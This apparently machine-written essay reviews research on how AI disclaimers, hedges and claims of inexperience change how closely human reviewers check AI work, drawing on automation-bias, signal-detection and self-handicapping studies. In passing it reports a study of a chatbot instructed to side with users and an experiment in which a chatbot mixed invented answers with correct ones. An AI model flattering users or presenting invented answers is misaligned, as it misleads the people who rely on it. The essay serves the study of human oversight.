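# How an AI's self-described limitations change how closely people check its work

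## Self-described limitations and how checking is measured

A self-described limitation is any statement, by an AI or on its behalf, that the AI may be wrong, unsure, inexperienced or unable to do something. AI systems often come with such statements. For example, a line under a chatbot's text box says that it can make mistakes, an answer begins with "I'm not certain, but", or a coding agent ends its summary by saying that it may have overlooked something. These statements matter most when a person has to check the output before anyone acts on it, because the person sees them along with the work and may check it differently as a result.

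Suppose an AI agent writes a ten-page report on a supplier's finances. One revenue figure is ten times the correct amount, and one source does not support the sentence that cites it. One reviewer (anyone who checks, grades or approves an AI's output) receives the report. A second reviewer, with the same training, receives the same report with a line added at the top: "I am new to this and may have missed things." The second reviewer might take the line as a warning and open every source, go easy on a beginner and let the bad citation go, or not read the line at all.

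Ordinary conversation gives some reason to expect people to go easier on an AI that admits its limits. Weatherall (2023), in *Disclaimer*, an encyclopedia entry on the study of conversation, traces the concept to the sociologists Hewitt and Stokes, who in 1975 discussed phrases such as "I know this sounds stupid", which speakers use to deflect a judgement they see coming. Experiments would have to show whether people treat software the same way, and a disclaimer could also make them more confident in what the AI says. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which studied how people respond to disclaimers in several fields, quotes a participant who took the AI's disclaimer as a sign that the system knew its limits and so had more confidence in the information. That is only one respondent, but it is enough to show that nobody can predict the direction of the effect from the wording.

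### Four kinds of self-description, and who chooses the words

A general disclaimer is a warning that applies equally to all outputs, so it gives a reviewer no reason to suspect one more than another. A hedge expresses uncertainty about a particular answer or part of one, so it can help the reviewer find mistakes, provided that the hedged parts are wrong more often than the rest. Claimed inexperience is a label or role that presents the AI as a novice or as having low competence. It describes the AI in general rather than any particular output. A humble tone consists of apologies, thanks for corrections and promises to try, and may include no claim about accuracy.

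Claims of inexperience and general disclaimers appear together in practice. The preface on the supplier report contains both ("I am new to this" and "may have missed things"), so an experiment that used the whole sentence could not show which part had the effect.

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) classified the wording of 50 published cases of chatbot output and grouped hedges, admissions of error and words like "try" as self-assessment. According to the paper, hedges may help people avoid relying on answers that could be incorrect, but they may also create the impression that the technology is a good judge of its own limits. If the AI hedges one paragraph but not the next, a reviewer may therefore assume that the unhedged paragraph is reliable.

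It also matters who chose the words, which is sometimes the model itself. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models and found a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice in 11% of 35,055 answers. The rate was 14% when the question came from a patient or caregiver and 6% when the same case came from a clinician, who is better equipped to check the advice. For 21 of the models, the rate was below 2%. Simply comparing how people treat answers with and without such a statement would therefore also mean comparing different models, questions and askers.

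An operator, the company or person who deploys the model, can add a label, such as a banner above the chat window. This is much easier to study, since the experimenter can switch the banner on and off without changing the output. An operator can also ask the model to hedge through the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model. One system prompt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tells the model to separate what it knows confidently from what it does not, with phrases like "you may want to verify this". The user sees a hedge in the model's voice, though the operator asked for it. Such an instruction can also change the rest of the answer, and the same prompt told the model to push back on users' mistakes, so a difference in how people respond may not come from the hedges.

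### Automation bias

Any of these statements has to work despite automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice although better evidence was available. A reviewer makes an omission error by skipping page six of the supplier report because the AI raised no concerns about it, and a commission error by approving a large order based on the inflated revenue figure when the supplier's accounts are on the desk.

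An early laboratory experiment shows both, and it is unusually relevant because the participants knew that the aid was imperfect. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, had 80 students fly simulated flights, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail, and that all the other instruments were always right. On the six events out of a hundred that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average; students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one made no such error. They did not overrate the aid, either. Their average estimate of its reliability was about 81%, when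 the true figure was 94%. They held a low opinion of it and followed it anyway, which is a poor omen for the idea that a disclaimer works by correcting people's opinion of the system. (The aided students still got more right overall, 88.7 events against 83.7, so the aid was worth having.)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a kind of DNA sequencing. The AI improved accuracy on average, but in 38 of the 560 aided judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right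 side after seeing a correct one. A ten-second countdown did not change how often the harmful switches happened (19 of 280 judgements both with and without it), but the experts' average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

The 7% covers only commission errors, as a share of all aided judgements. In many of those judgements the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the error rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Noise could also inflate the 7%, because the experts never did a second round without the AI, and a person who estimates the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes cross a threshold unaided.

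The same errors look far more common when they are counted only over cases where the AI was wrong than when they are counted over every judgement. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, illustrates this by separating images with correct AI suggestions from those with wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were all correct to build the system's credibility. The task is different and the set-up harsher, and the sixty-point gap for inexperienced radiologists may include help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones.

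Measuring omission errors requires a comparison group without the aid, since people also miss things when working alone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used one, and found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when there was no software at all. A self-described limitation is in effect a very short instruction, and such warnings may do little to prevent either type of error. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

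### What a study can record

Researchers have measured quite different things when studying whether an AI's statement about its own limitations changes how closely people check its work, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating one measure as a substitute for another.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. According to the review *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance, particularly when a system is too complex to understand completely. But trust can change without a matching change in reliance, as Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong.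 The banner lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends. Measuring only trust would therefore have made the banner look effective.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It rises when people accept good advice as well as bad. In 67 judgements, the pathologists crossed the threshold to match the AI, and 29 of those changes were improvements. An agreement rate would count all 67 alike. Overreliance is a narrower measure that counts only the cases in which the person accepts a wrong output.

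Verification effort means observable checking, such as opening sources, running tests or spending time. People's own reports of checking are weaker evidence. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, but nobody observed them doing it. Even observed effort doesn't show that the checking succeeded, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on the wrong page.

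Grades are a separate measure. Our second reviewer may notice both faults in the supplier report and still give it a B because a novice wrote it. This is leniency, which includes both giving a better grade to work of the same quality and demanding stronger evidence before calling something an error. A lenient grade does little harm if the corrections still get made, but it does a great deal of harm if people downstream see only the grade.

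Review protects people only if reviewers detect errors. Studies of self-description measure error detection least often, partly because someone has to know in advance which outputs are wrong. Researchers usually solve this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who objects to everything catches every error, so counting the errors caught is not enough to measure how well someone checks. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint tone in noise, separates the ability to detect something from the readiness to report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, to measure separately how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they report an error, given what they have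 seen.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts a proportion to a score on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the model behind the formulas, each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for outputs that are wrong. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions for wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a higher c means fewer objections.

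Now take 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and three reviewers.

| Reviewer | H | F | Wrong outputs missed (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 16 | 1.68 | 0 |
| More lenient | 0.60 | about 0.08 | 8 | about 6 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Less attentive | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8 | 32 | 0.51 | 0 |

The lenient reviewer and the inattentive one both miss eight errors, twice as many as the baseline, so researchers who counted only caught errors could not tell them apart. The lenient reviewer still distinguishes good work from bad as well as before, but is less willing to object. The inattentive reviewer objects to 44 outputs, more than any other reviewer, and most of those objections are wrong.

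Overall accuracy is also misleading here. The baseline reviewer judges 80 of the 100 outputs correctly. The lenient reviewer misses twice as many errors but judges about 86 outputs correctly, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones and a lenient reviewer flags fewer of them.

Whether leniency is a fault depends on the stakes. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, use the same formulas for catching errors and give the standard rule for the best threshold. The rule multiplies the ratio of right to wrong outputs by how much a false alarm matters relative to a miss. With 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, and a false alarm mattering as much as a miss, the best c for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 is 0.82, so even the lenient reviewer objects too readily.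 If a miss matters four times as much as a false alarm, the best c is 0, and the lenient reviewer lets through errors that should be stopped. A tenfold error in a supplier's revenue presumably falls under the second case.

The two reviewers also need different remedies. More time or better sources will do little for someone who already sees the problems and excuses them. That reviewer needs a reason to object sooner, such as a plain statement of the harm a missed error can do, or perhaps a copy of the report without the preface. Telling the inattentive reviewer to be stricter would backfire, because at a d′ of 0.51 they would have to flag about 50 of the 80 right outputs to catch 16 of the 20 errors again. This reviewer needs better access to the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists badly designed interfaces, too little viewing time, and gaps in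 attention, motivation or training among the reasons people miss relevant cues.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides experimental evidence that people's criterion can shift without a significant change in sensitivity. In the study, 290 people decided whether sets of words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received its recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than without AI), but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. The difference in c was largest in the group whose recommendations came with explanations and uncertainty cues, although the design cannot separate the effects of the two. A "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching the AI in an error, so the result shows that an interface can shift people's standard of evidence,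 but not that people review a modest AI's work more leniently.

That difference in what counts as a hit makes results in this literature easy to misread. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting the AI's advice when it is correct, and a false alarm is accepting it when it is wrong. Recoding the same decisions this way leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c indicates reluctance to accept advice in this paper and leniency under the other convention.

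Small samples also make d′ hard to estimate. A reviewer who catches every planted error has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. A perfect score on 20 errors then becomes 20.5/21, or 0.98, but a perfect score on three becomes 3.5/4, or 0.88, so the second reviewer looks less sensitive only because the test was shorter. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating d′ across several items. They also want true but surprising statements placed among the errors, because people can score well by suspecting everything if the test counts only caught errors.

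d′ and c still do not correspond neatly to attention and leniency. If the baseline reviewer checks half of the outputs with the usual care and approves the other half unread, H drops to 0.40 and F to 0.10, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. These values suggest that the reviewer has become less perceptive and more lenient, but all that changed is that the reviewer left fifty outputs unopened. Only a record of which files the reviewer opened, and for how long, would show this.

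## Claimed inexperience: kinder ratings and changed reliance

A reviewer who reads "I am new to this" at the top of the supplier report starts with lower expectations than one who doesn't. Two psychological theories predict opposite effects on the reviewer's judgement. According to assimilation theory, people's perceptions shift towards their expectations, so a reviewer who expects beginner's work is more likely to see it in the report and mark it down. According to contrast theory, people judge by the gap between expectation and experience, so ten competent pages from a self-declared beginner are a pleasant surprise and earn a better grade than the same pages from a supposed expert.

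A simple formula covers both. Let P be the quality a reviewer would see in the work without any label, E the quality the label leads the reviewer to expect, and R the rating:

R = P + k(E − P)

A positive k gives assimilation and a negative k gives contrast. Suppose the work would get 7 out of 10 without a label, and the preface leads the reviewer to expect a 4. The rating is 6.4 if k is 0.2 and 7.6 if k is −0.2. With contrast, low expectations also reduce the penalty for bad work. If k is −0.2, a report that would otherwise get a 3 gets 2.8 from a reviewer who expected a 4, but 2.0 from one who expected an 8.

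### One chatbot under several labels

Earlier evidence supported each theory. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a good review of it and lower after a bad one, as assimilation predicts. It also cites users of voice assistants who stumbled on clever hidden commands, came to expect more, and were disappointed when they reached the system's limits, as contrast predicts.

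To test the theories against each other, the researchers changed only the label on a chatbot. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who took turns typing its replies without knowing which label the participant had seen. Participants had to plan a trip from Montreal, choosing a hotel and two flights that met a list of requirements. The workers looked up the options in a database, kept their tone neutral, and replied that they had no information when the database didn't cover a question.

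Before the chat, each participant read one sentence about what the bot was "modeled after". The labels came from a pre-test in which other people rated how competent and warm each one sounded. "Trained professional travel assistant" sounded competent and warm, "shrewd travel executive" competent and cold, "toddler" incompetent and warm, and "inexperienced teenager" incompetent and cold. A fifth group saw no label. The researchers dropped 13 people who suspected they had been talking to a human, which left 140.

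The labels changed what people expected. On a five-point scale, participants who had seen a low-competence label expected a usability of 2.41, compared with 3.10 for those who had seen a high-competence label and 2.99 for those who had seen none. After the chat, the order was reversed.

| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | Low-competence labels | High-competence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 4.02 | 3.58 |
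| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with or help the AI | 4.39 | 3.69 |

All three differences were significant and fit contrast theory. Warmth had the opposite effect, at least for cooperation. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot labeled warm (4.23) than with one labeled cold (3.85), which fits assimilation. A friendly admission of inexperience combines low competence with warmth, so both effects would raise the bot's ratings.

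These ratings describe people's experience with the AI. The study included no seeded errors and did not measure whether anyone caught a mistake. The closest measure of checking was one of the four statements in the usability scale, "I spent too much time correcting things with this AI system", which records how people felt about correcting. The chat logs showed no significant differences between labels in the kinds of words people used, even though the ratings differed.

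A second experiment asked how low the claim has to go. It used five labels that all sounded warm, with about 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Only "toddler" differed significantly from any other label. On willingness to cooperate, "toddler" again came out well ahead, at 4.50, but "middle schooler", the next label up in competence, had the lowest score of the five at 3.52. Participants who saw no label judged the bot to be about as competent as a recent graduate, so "toddler" was an absurd understatement, and that seems to be what paid off. "I am new to this" is surely closer to "recent graduate", which gained almost nothing over "trained professional". (With groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. And in the first experiment the advantage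 of a low-competence label did not depend significantly on warmth, so there is no sign that "toddler" did all the work there.)

The third experiment is less often noticed and harder to reconcile with the idea that modesty makes people more patient. Eighty new people read a label but never used the bot. They were much less willing to try one with a low-competence label (1.50 against 2.95). They also scored lower on an index that averaged how likely they were to cooperate with the AI and how likely they were to tolerate its errors (1.58 against 2.80). So the label did not make people more forgiving in advance. Kinder ratings appeared only after people had received a quarter of an hour of good service from a human professional, who they believed was a machine with a toddler's competence. It is unknown how people would have responded to bad service, which is the case that matters for review.

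A label may also have no effect on people's expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told people doing a letter-discrimination task that an AI would adapt the interface and make them either better or worse at it. There was no AI, and people expected to do well whichever description they had read. A replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. People who disregard a warning that an AI will make them worse may well disregard a note that it "may have missed things". Positive descriptions seem to have more effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), descriptions of an adaptive system changed how well people expected to do, and those expectations shrank only slightly once they had used it, though their performance did not change.

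### Automated aids introduced as novices

Studies of automated aids have mostly measured whether people act on the advice, and people tend to do so less when the aid is described as less expert. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) in which people screened 200 simulated pieces of luggage for contraband with help from an adviser. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was a human or a machine, whether they introduced it as a novice or an expert, and whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time.

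People trusted the "expert" machine more, but whether they kept following it depended on how accurate it was. When the machine was right only 70% of the time, they complied more with the "expert" at first, but the difference faded as they learned how often it was wrong, and by the end they complied more with the "novice". They also judged the "expert" to be more reliable than the "novice" at 90% accuracy and less reliable at 70%, although the two were equally accurate in each case.

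That looks like assimilation when the aid was good and contrast when it was poor. People may see what they expected when their experience is fairly close to the label, and react against the label when the gap is too wide to overlook. That would also explain why only the "toddler" label raised ratings much among Khadpe and colleagues' participants. This explanation fits both studies, but it is a guess, because neither was designed to test it.

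People still rely to some extent on a machine labeled a "novice." In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, a dissertation on luggage screening, Madhavan (2005) found that people depended more on "novice" machines than on "novice" humans. Errors reduced compliance most when the machine was labeled an "expert," and compliance then fell well below that with "expert" humans.

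In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a later paper that discusses the 2007 experiment, Madhavan writes that people with "novice" aids were probably more sensitive to "easy" errors, in which the aid missed a target that the person spotted without trouble. Spain reads the same experiment as showing that people are more forgiving of novices' errors. Both could be true if an easy miss confirms a low opinion of the aid while a hard one seems excusable, but both are hedged interpretations. In the supplier report, the tenfold revenue figure is an easy error for anyone who knows the company, but a reviewer has to open the source to see that the citation doesn't support its sentence. A preface could make the reviewer more alert to the first error without making them more likely to catch the second.

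Spain's own experiment is the most informative on labels, because it reports trust, behaviour and signal-detection measures together. Students searched radar images for enemy soldiers and vehicles. Each image stayed on the screen for one second, then an aid gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%. On a quarter of the trials it gave no advice. The confidence figures were accurate, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target, and likewise for the other two levels.

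Half of the 80 students in the main analysis read that their aid came from a small technical college, had "relatively ineffective" algorithms and fell short of the standard for military systems. The other half read that theirs came from the country's top military research firm, set the standard for such systems and was already in use in the Middle East. Only the descriptions differed; the aids were identical. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before starting.

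| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (7-point scale) | 4.82 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Trust in each diagnosis (5-point scale) | 2.92 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Compliance (share of advised trials on which students reported a target) | 0.58 | 0.52 | Yes |
| False alarms (share of target-free images on which students reported a target) | 0.51 | 0.45 | Yes |
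| Criterion, c | −0.17 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Perceived reliability of the aid | 56.6% | 50.4% | No (p = 0.06) |
| d′, clear images, aid 25% confident | 0.63 | 0.95 | Not tested |
| d′, clear images, aid 50% confident | 0.49 | 0.79 | Not tested |
| d′, clear images, aid 75% confident | 0.43 | 0.48 | Not tested |

A hit in this task means reporting a target that is there. Since the aid always suggested that a target was present, reporting one meant agreeing with the aid, and a negative c shows a tendency to agree. Students had this tendency under both labels, but it was stronger with the "expert". If a hit is instead defined as catching an error by the aid, c becomes 0.17 for the "expert" and 0.03 for the "novice", so students were less lenient towards the "novice".

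Students with the "novice" made fewer false alarms, which usually meant accepting a wrong suggestion (the false-alarm rate also includes the trials without advice). In that sense they caught more of its mistakes, but they also turned down more good suggestions. The average c and false-alarm rates imply that students found roughly 62% of the targets with the "expert" and 57% with the "novice". Students with the "novice" were harder to persuade whether the aid was right or wrong, and overall scores did not differ significantly by label.

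The d′ rows suggest that students with the "novice" told targets from non-targets somewhat better on clear images, perhaps because the poor description made them look harder. Spain did not test d′ by label. With 40 students in each group and standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8, even the two larger differences would fall just short of significance if tested individually. The result would be important if it held up, because a warning should improve discrimination, but it needs a study designed to test it.

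The label also mattered more when people could not see for themselves. Spain and Bliss gave the same task to 41 students in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. With clear images, the label made no significant difference. With degraded images and an aid that was 50% confident, students with the "expert" reported a target on an average of 15.7 of 24 trials, compared with 12.8 for students with the "novice", and had a false-alarm rate of 68%, compared with 58%. At 75% confidence, the gap in false alarms was wider (87% against 74%) but not statistically significant. At 25% confidence, the label made no difference. Similarly, a reviewer who has the supplier's accounts might ignore the preface, while one who cannot check the figures would have little else to judge by.

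Telling people that an aid is unproven does not necessarily make them trust or rely on it less than telling them nothing about it, though. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students look for knives in 400 luggage images. Half knew only that they would have an automated aid. The other half also read how the aid had been developed, what it did, and that it was new and its credibility was not yet established. The second group trusted the aid more (6.90 against 5.59). When the aid was right 70% of the time, they also agreed more often with its verdict that a bag was clean (74% against 63%). They agreed more often with its alarms too (62% against 55%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

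We can't attribute the gain to the admission of inexperience, because the same text also explained how the system worked. But AI models often combine such a caveat with an informative account of what they did. A statement like "I am new to this, and I compared the revenue figures in three filings" may reassure readers more than it warns them.

The effect of a label fades as people gain experience with the aid. Spain describes an experiment by Mayer (2008) using a simulated warehouse, in which people who expected an aid to do well relied on it more than people who expected it to do badly, but only during the first session. In Spain's and Madhavan's experiments, participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who reviews one report and learns months later, or never, whether its figures were right doesn't get that immediate feedback, so a first impression could last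 much longer.

### Does a kinder rating mean a laxer check?

Khadpe and colleagues' chatbot study did not measure whether people trusted particular answers or checked them, so its ratings alone don't show that people check a modest AI's work less closely. Drawing that conclusion from the ratings assumes that people who rate a system more kindly also trust its output more, and that people who trust its output check it less.

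Trust does not always predict behaviour well. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, had people choose a route for a military convoy with advice from both a human and a machine, and found that trust predicted reliance well. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found only a weak correlation between trust and compliance, and cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which the average correlation was weaker still. It attributes this to trust and compliance having different causes. A heavy workload can make people comply more without trusting more, and people can keep complying with an unreliable system after they stop trusting it. A label also seems to affect trust more than compliance. In Spain's data, a difference in initial trust of more than one point on a seven-point scale went with a difference in compliance of six percentage points.

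The results on labels don't support the inference, and they point in different directions. People liked the "toddler" chatbot better than the "professional", but Spain's students agreed less with the "novice" aid than with the "expert". These findings are compatible because the first group was looking back on a service that had gone well, while the second had to decide repeatedly whether to believe a machine that was often wrong. A reviewer of the supplier report has to make both kinds of judgment. They might grade the report generously because it seems impressive for a beginner, and still query the revenue figure more readily than they would have queried an expert's. A study would then find leniency or vigilance depending on whether it collected only the grades or only the objections.

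If a claim of inexperience is true, the work contains more errors, and the reviewer should object more readily. When false alarms and misses matter equally, the baseline reviewer in the earlier example does best with a c of 0.82, which catches about 51% of the errors. If that reviewer believes the preface and expects 40 wrong outputs in 100 instead of 20, the best c drops to 0.24, which catches about 73%. Spain's students also moved toward being stricter, although the claim was false in their case, since the two aids performed identically. A reviewer who becomes more lenient is responding to something other than the information in the claim, perhaps sympathy, pleasant surprise, or a feeling that a beginner should face a lower standard.

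### People who excuse their work in advance

Psychologists have studied how observers judge people who self-handicap, meaning they create or claim an obstacle to their own performance so that a failure will reflect less on their ability. Self-handicapping is closer to an AI's preface about its limitations than an experimenter's label is, because the excuse comes from the one being judged.

Levesque, Lowe and Mendenhall (2001), in *Self-Handicapping as a Method of Self-Presentation*, gave 83 psychology students a survey that another student had supposedly filled in just before an exam. In both versions the student had studied, but in one they then went to bed at midnight, and in the other they went to a party, had "a few too many beers" and got to bed at three. The readers then opened an envelope with the student's grade, an A− or a D. After a D, they blamed the drinker's ability less than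 the other student's (2.90 against 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6). After an A−, they gave the drinker no significant extra credit for ability (4.75 against 4.62). Overall, they considered the drinker less competent and less responsible, though more sociable. The grades they predicted for the two students' next exam did not differ significantly.

In a side finding that may matter more for AI, readers rated the drinker who failed as more honest than the sober student who failed (6.52 against 5.48), because they suspected the sober student of exaggerating how much they had studied. Admitting a weakness made the rest of the account more believable. If reviewers respond to an AI the same way, its admission that it may have missed things could make the figures that follow it look more trustworthy.

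The closest study of verbal excuses is *Self-Handicapping and Interpersonal Trade-Offs* (Rhodewalt et al., 1995). Men evaluated people who, before and during a task, claimed low effort, anxiety or impairment by a drug, or who made no excuse. The performances were objectively equivalent, but the men judged them more negatively when they came with an excuse, which is an example of assimilation. The men did not know the performers' scores, so they had to judge the work itself, as a reviewer does. When performers claimed anxiety or drug impairment, the men saw a poorer performance and inferred lower ability from it.

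Observers gave less favourable feedback to people who claimed low effort or drug impairment than to people who made no excuse, but claiming anxiety did not have the same effect. An observer can therefore think less of the work without giving harsher feedback. Saying "I am new to this" is more like claiming anxiety than claiming low effort, and if people treat it similarly, a written grade could be kinder than the grader's actual opinion.

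Other studies found that observers think better of people with a handicap. Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026), in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, offer a model that accounts for both results. An observer starts with some belief about a person's ability and updates it on the outcome:

P(ability | outcome, γ) ∝ P(outcome | ability, γ) × P(ability)

Here γ is the share of ability that the handicap leaves available. Failing with γ at 0.5 is weak evidence of low ability, because even a fairly able person would often fail at half strength, while passing is impressive. A naive observer makes only these inferences, but a sophisticated observer also knows that the person chose the handicap and adjusts P(ability) for the sort of person who would choose it.

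Two experiments with 200 people each tested the model using an imaginary quiz show. Contestants answered 20 questions and needed eight correct answers to pass, but some were scored on only ten of their answers, picked at random, which made passing much harder. Naive observers gave a contestant who failed on ten answers a competence rating of about 35 out of 100, compared with about 17 for one who failed on twenty. When observers knew that contestants could choose to be scored on ten, and had played the role of contestants themselves, the rating for failing on ten fell by 3.4 points in one experiment and 7.0 in the other, which was only part of the 18-point benefit.

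The model also shows a limit of the analogy with an AI. A handicap is an obstacle that hides ability, and it enters the formula through γ. "I was tired", for example, leaves open how good I am when rested. "I am new to this" describes the ability itself and lowers P(ability), so it makes a mistake less surprising but cannot explain it away as tiredness can. Statements that would work as true handicaps for an AI include "I could not open two of the filings" and "I had no access to the supplier's accounts". Going by the quiz show, reviewers should be more forgiving of the AI after such statements. They should also find them more useful, because they can open the two filings themselves.

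### When the AI makes the claim itself

Apart from these studies of people, every label so far came from an experimenter. The chatbot in the travel study did not call itself a toddler, and Spain's aid did not describe its own algorithms as flawed. The source matters because people can draw different inferences from the same words when they come from the AI rather than a third party. A third party has no obvious reason to run down the product. If an AI runs itself down, a reviewer might think it is being honest, like the student who admitted to the party, or making excuses, like Rhodewalt's performers. The reviewer might also think it is repeating what its developer told it to write, and may then learn to skip such statements.

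Khadpe and colleagues came close to proposing that an AI claim inexperience itself. They found that low-competence labels put new users off but pleased those who stayed, so they suggested advertising a chatbot as competent and lowering expectations once the conversation starts. The chatbot could say "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours" and ask for patience with mistakes. They did not test this design idea. Asking for patience may be harmless for a travel assistant, but it is the wrong request in work that someone has to approve, because the reviewer needs to catch mistakes.

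Experiments with language models have not filled this gap. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and competence, each at three levels. People talked to it about biology, history, lifestyle or relationships, then rated it for trust, competence and usefulness, among other qualities. But a chatbot made to act less competent may give worse answers, so lower ratings could be accurate. A test of claimed inexperience has to keep the answers the same and change only the claim, as the travel study did.

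*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to language models' errors, lists an experiment that comes closer to what is needed. People took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones, and the researchers measured sensitivity and response bias separately. The experiment tested politeness rather than claimed inexperience, but changing one line would replace the polite wording with "I am new to this." Apart from an experiment that varied an agent's persona and counted how often people clicked on its sources, research on novice labels offers little evidence about checking itself. It includes no experiment in which reviewers receive the same finished AI work, with the same seeded errors, and only some of them read that a beginner wrote it.

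## General disclaimers about possible mistakes

A general disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", appears under every answer, regardless of the question or how well the model handled it. It is less specific than a claim of inexperience, which at least describes the AI that did the work. An operator can easily add a general disclaimer without knowing where the system goes wrong.

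A general disclaimer reads the same whether the output is right or wrong, so it cannot by itself raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell the two apart. It can still help by changing how many errors the reviewer expects, which should move the criterion, meaning how much evidence the reviewer needs before judging an output wrong. It can also prompt the reviewer to open the sources, and what the reviewer finds there may raise d′.

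A disclaimer could help readers catch many more errors if it corrected their expectations of how often the AI is wrong. With false alarms and misses weighted equally, the baseline reviewer from the earlier example does best by catching about 51% of the errors when 20 outputs in 100 are wrong. If the same reviewer believed that only 5 in 100 were wrong, the best c would be 1.75, which catches just 18%. Correcting this belief would nearly triple the share of errors caught, but it would also raise the share of right outputs wrongly flagged from 0.5% to about 5%. However, "can make mistakes" gives no error rate, and a reader who already knows that chatbots err learns nothing new from it.

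### From the screen to a check

*The Transparency Trap* summarises research on warnings that treats compliance as a sequence in which people notice a warning, understand it and respond to it. For reviewing AI output, it helps to split the response into two steps, judging that the warning is relevant to the output in hand and acting on it, because a person can accept that AI makes mistakes without thinking that this answer contains one.

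Losses at each step multiply. To use invented figures, suppose 70% of reviewers notice the line, 90% of those understand it, 40% of those think it applies to the supplier report, and half of those open a source. Only about 13% of all reviewers would then open one. A banner so large that everyone notices it would raise that to just 18%, so a more prominent warning can help less than expected.

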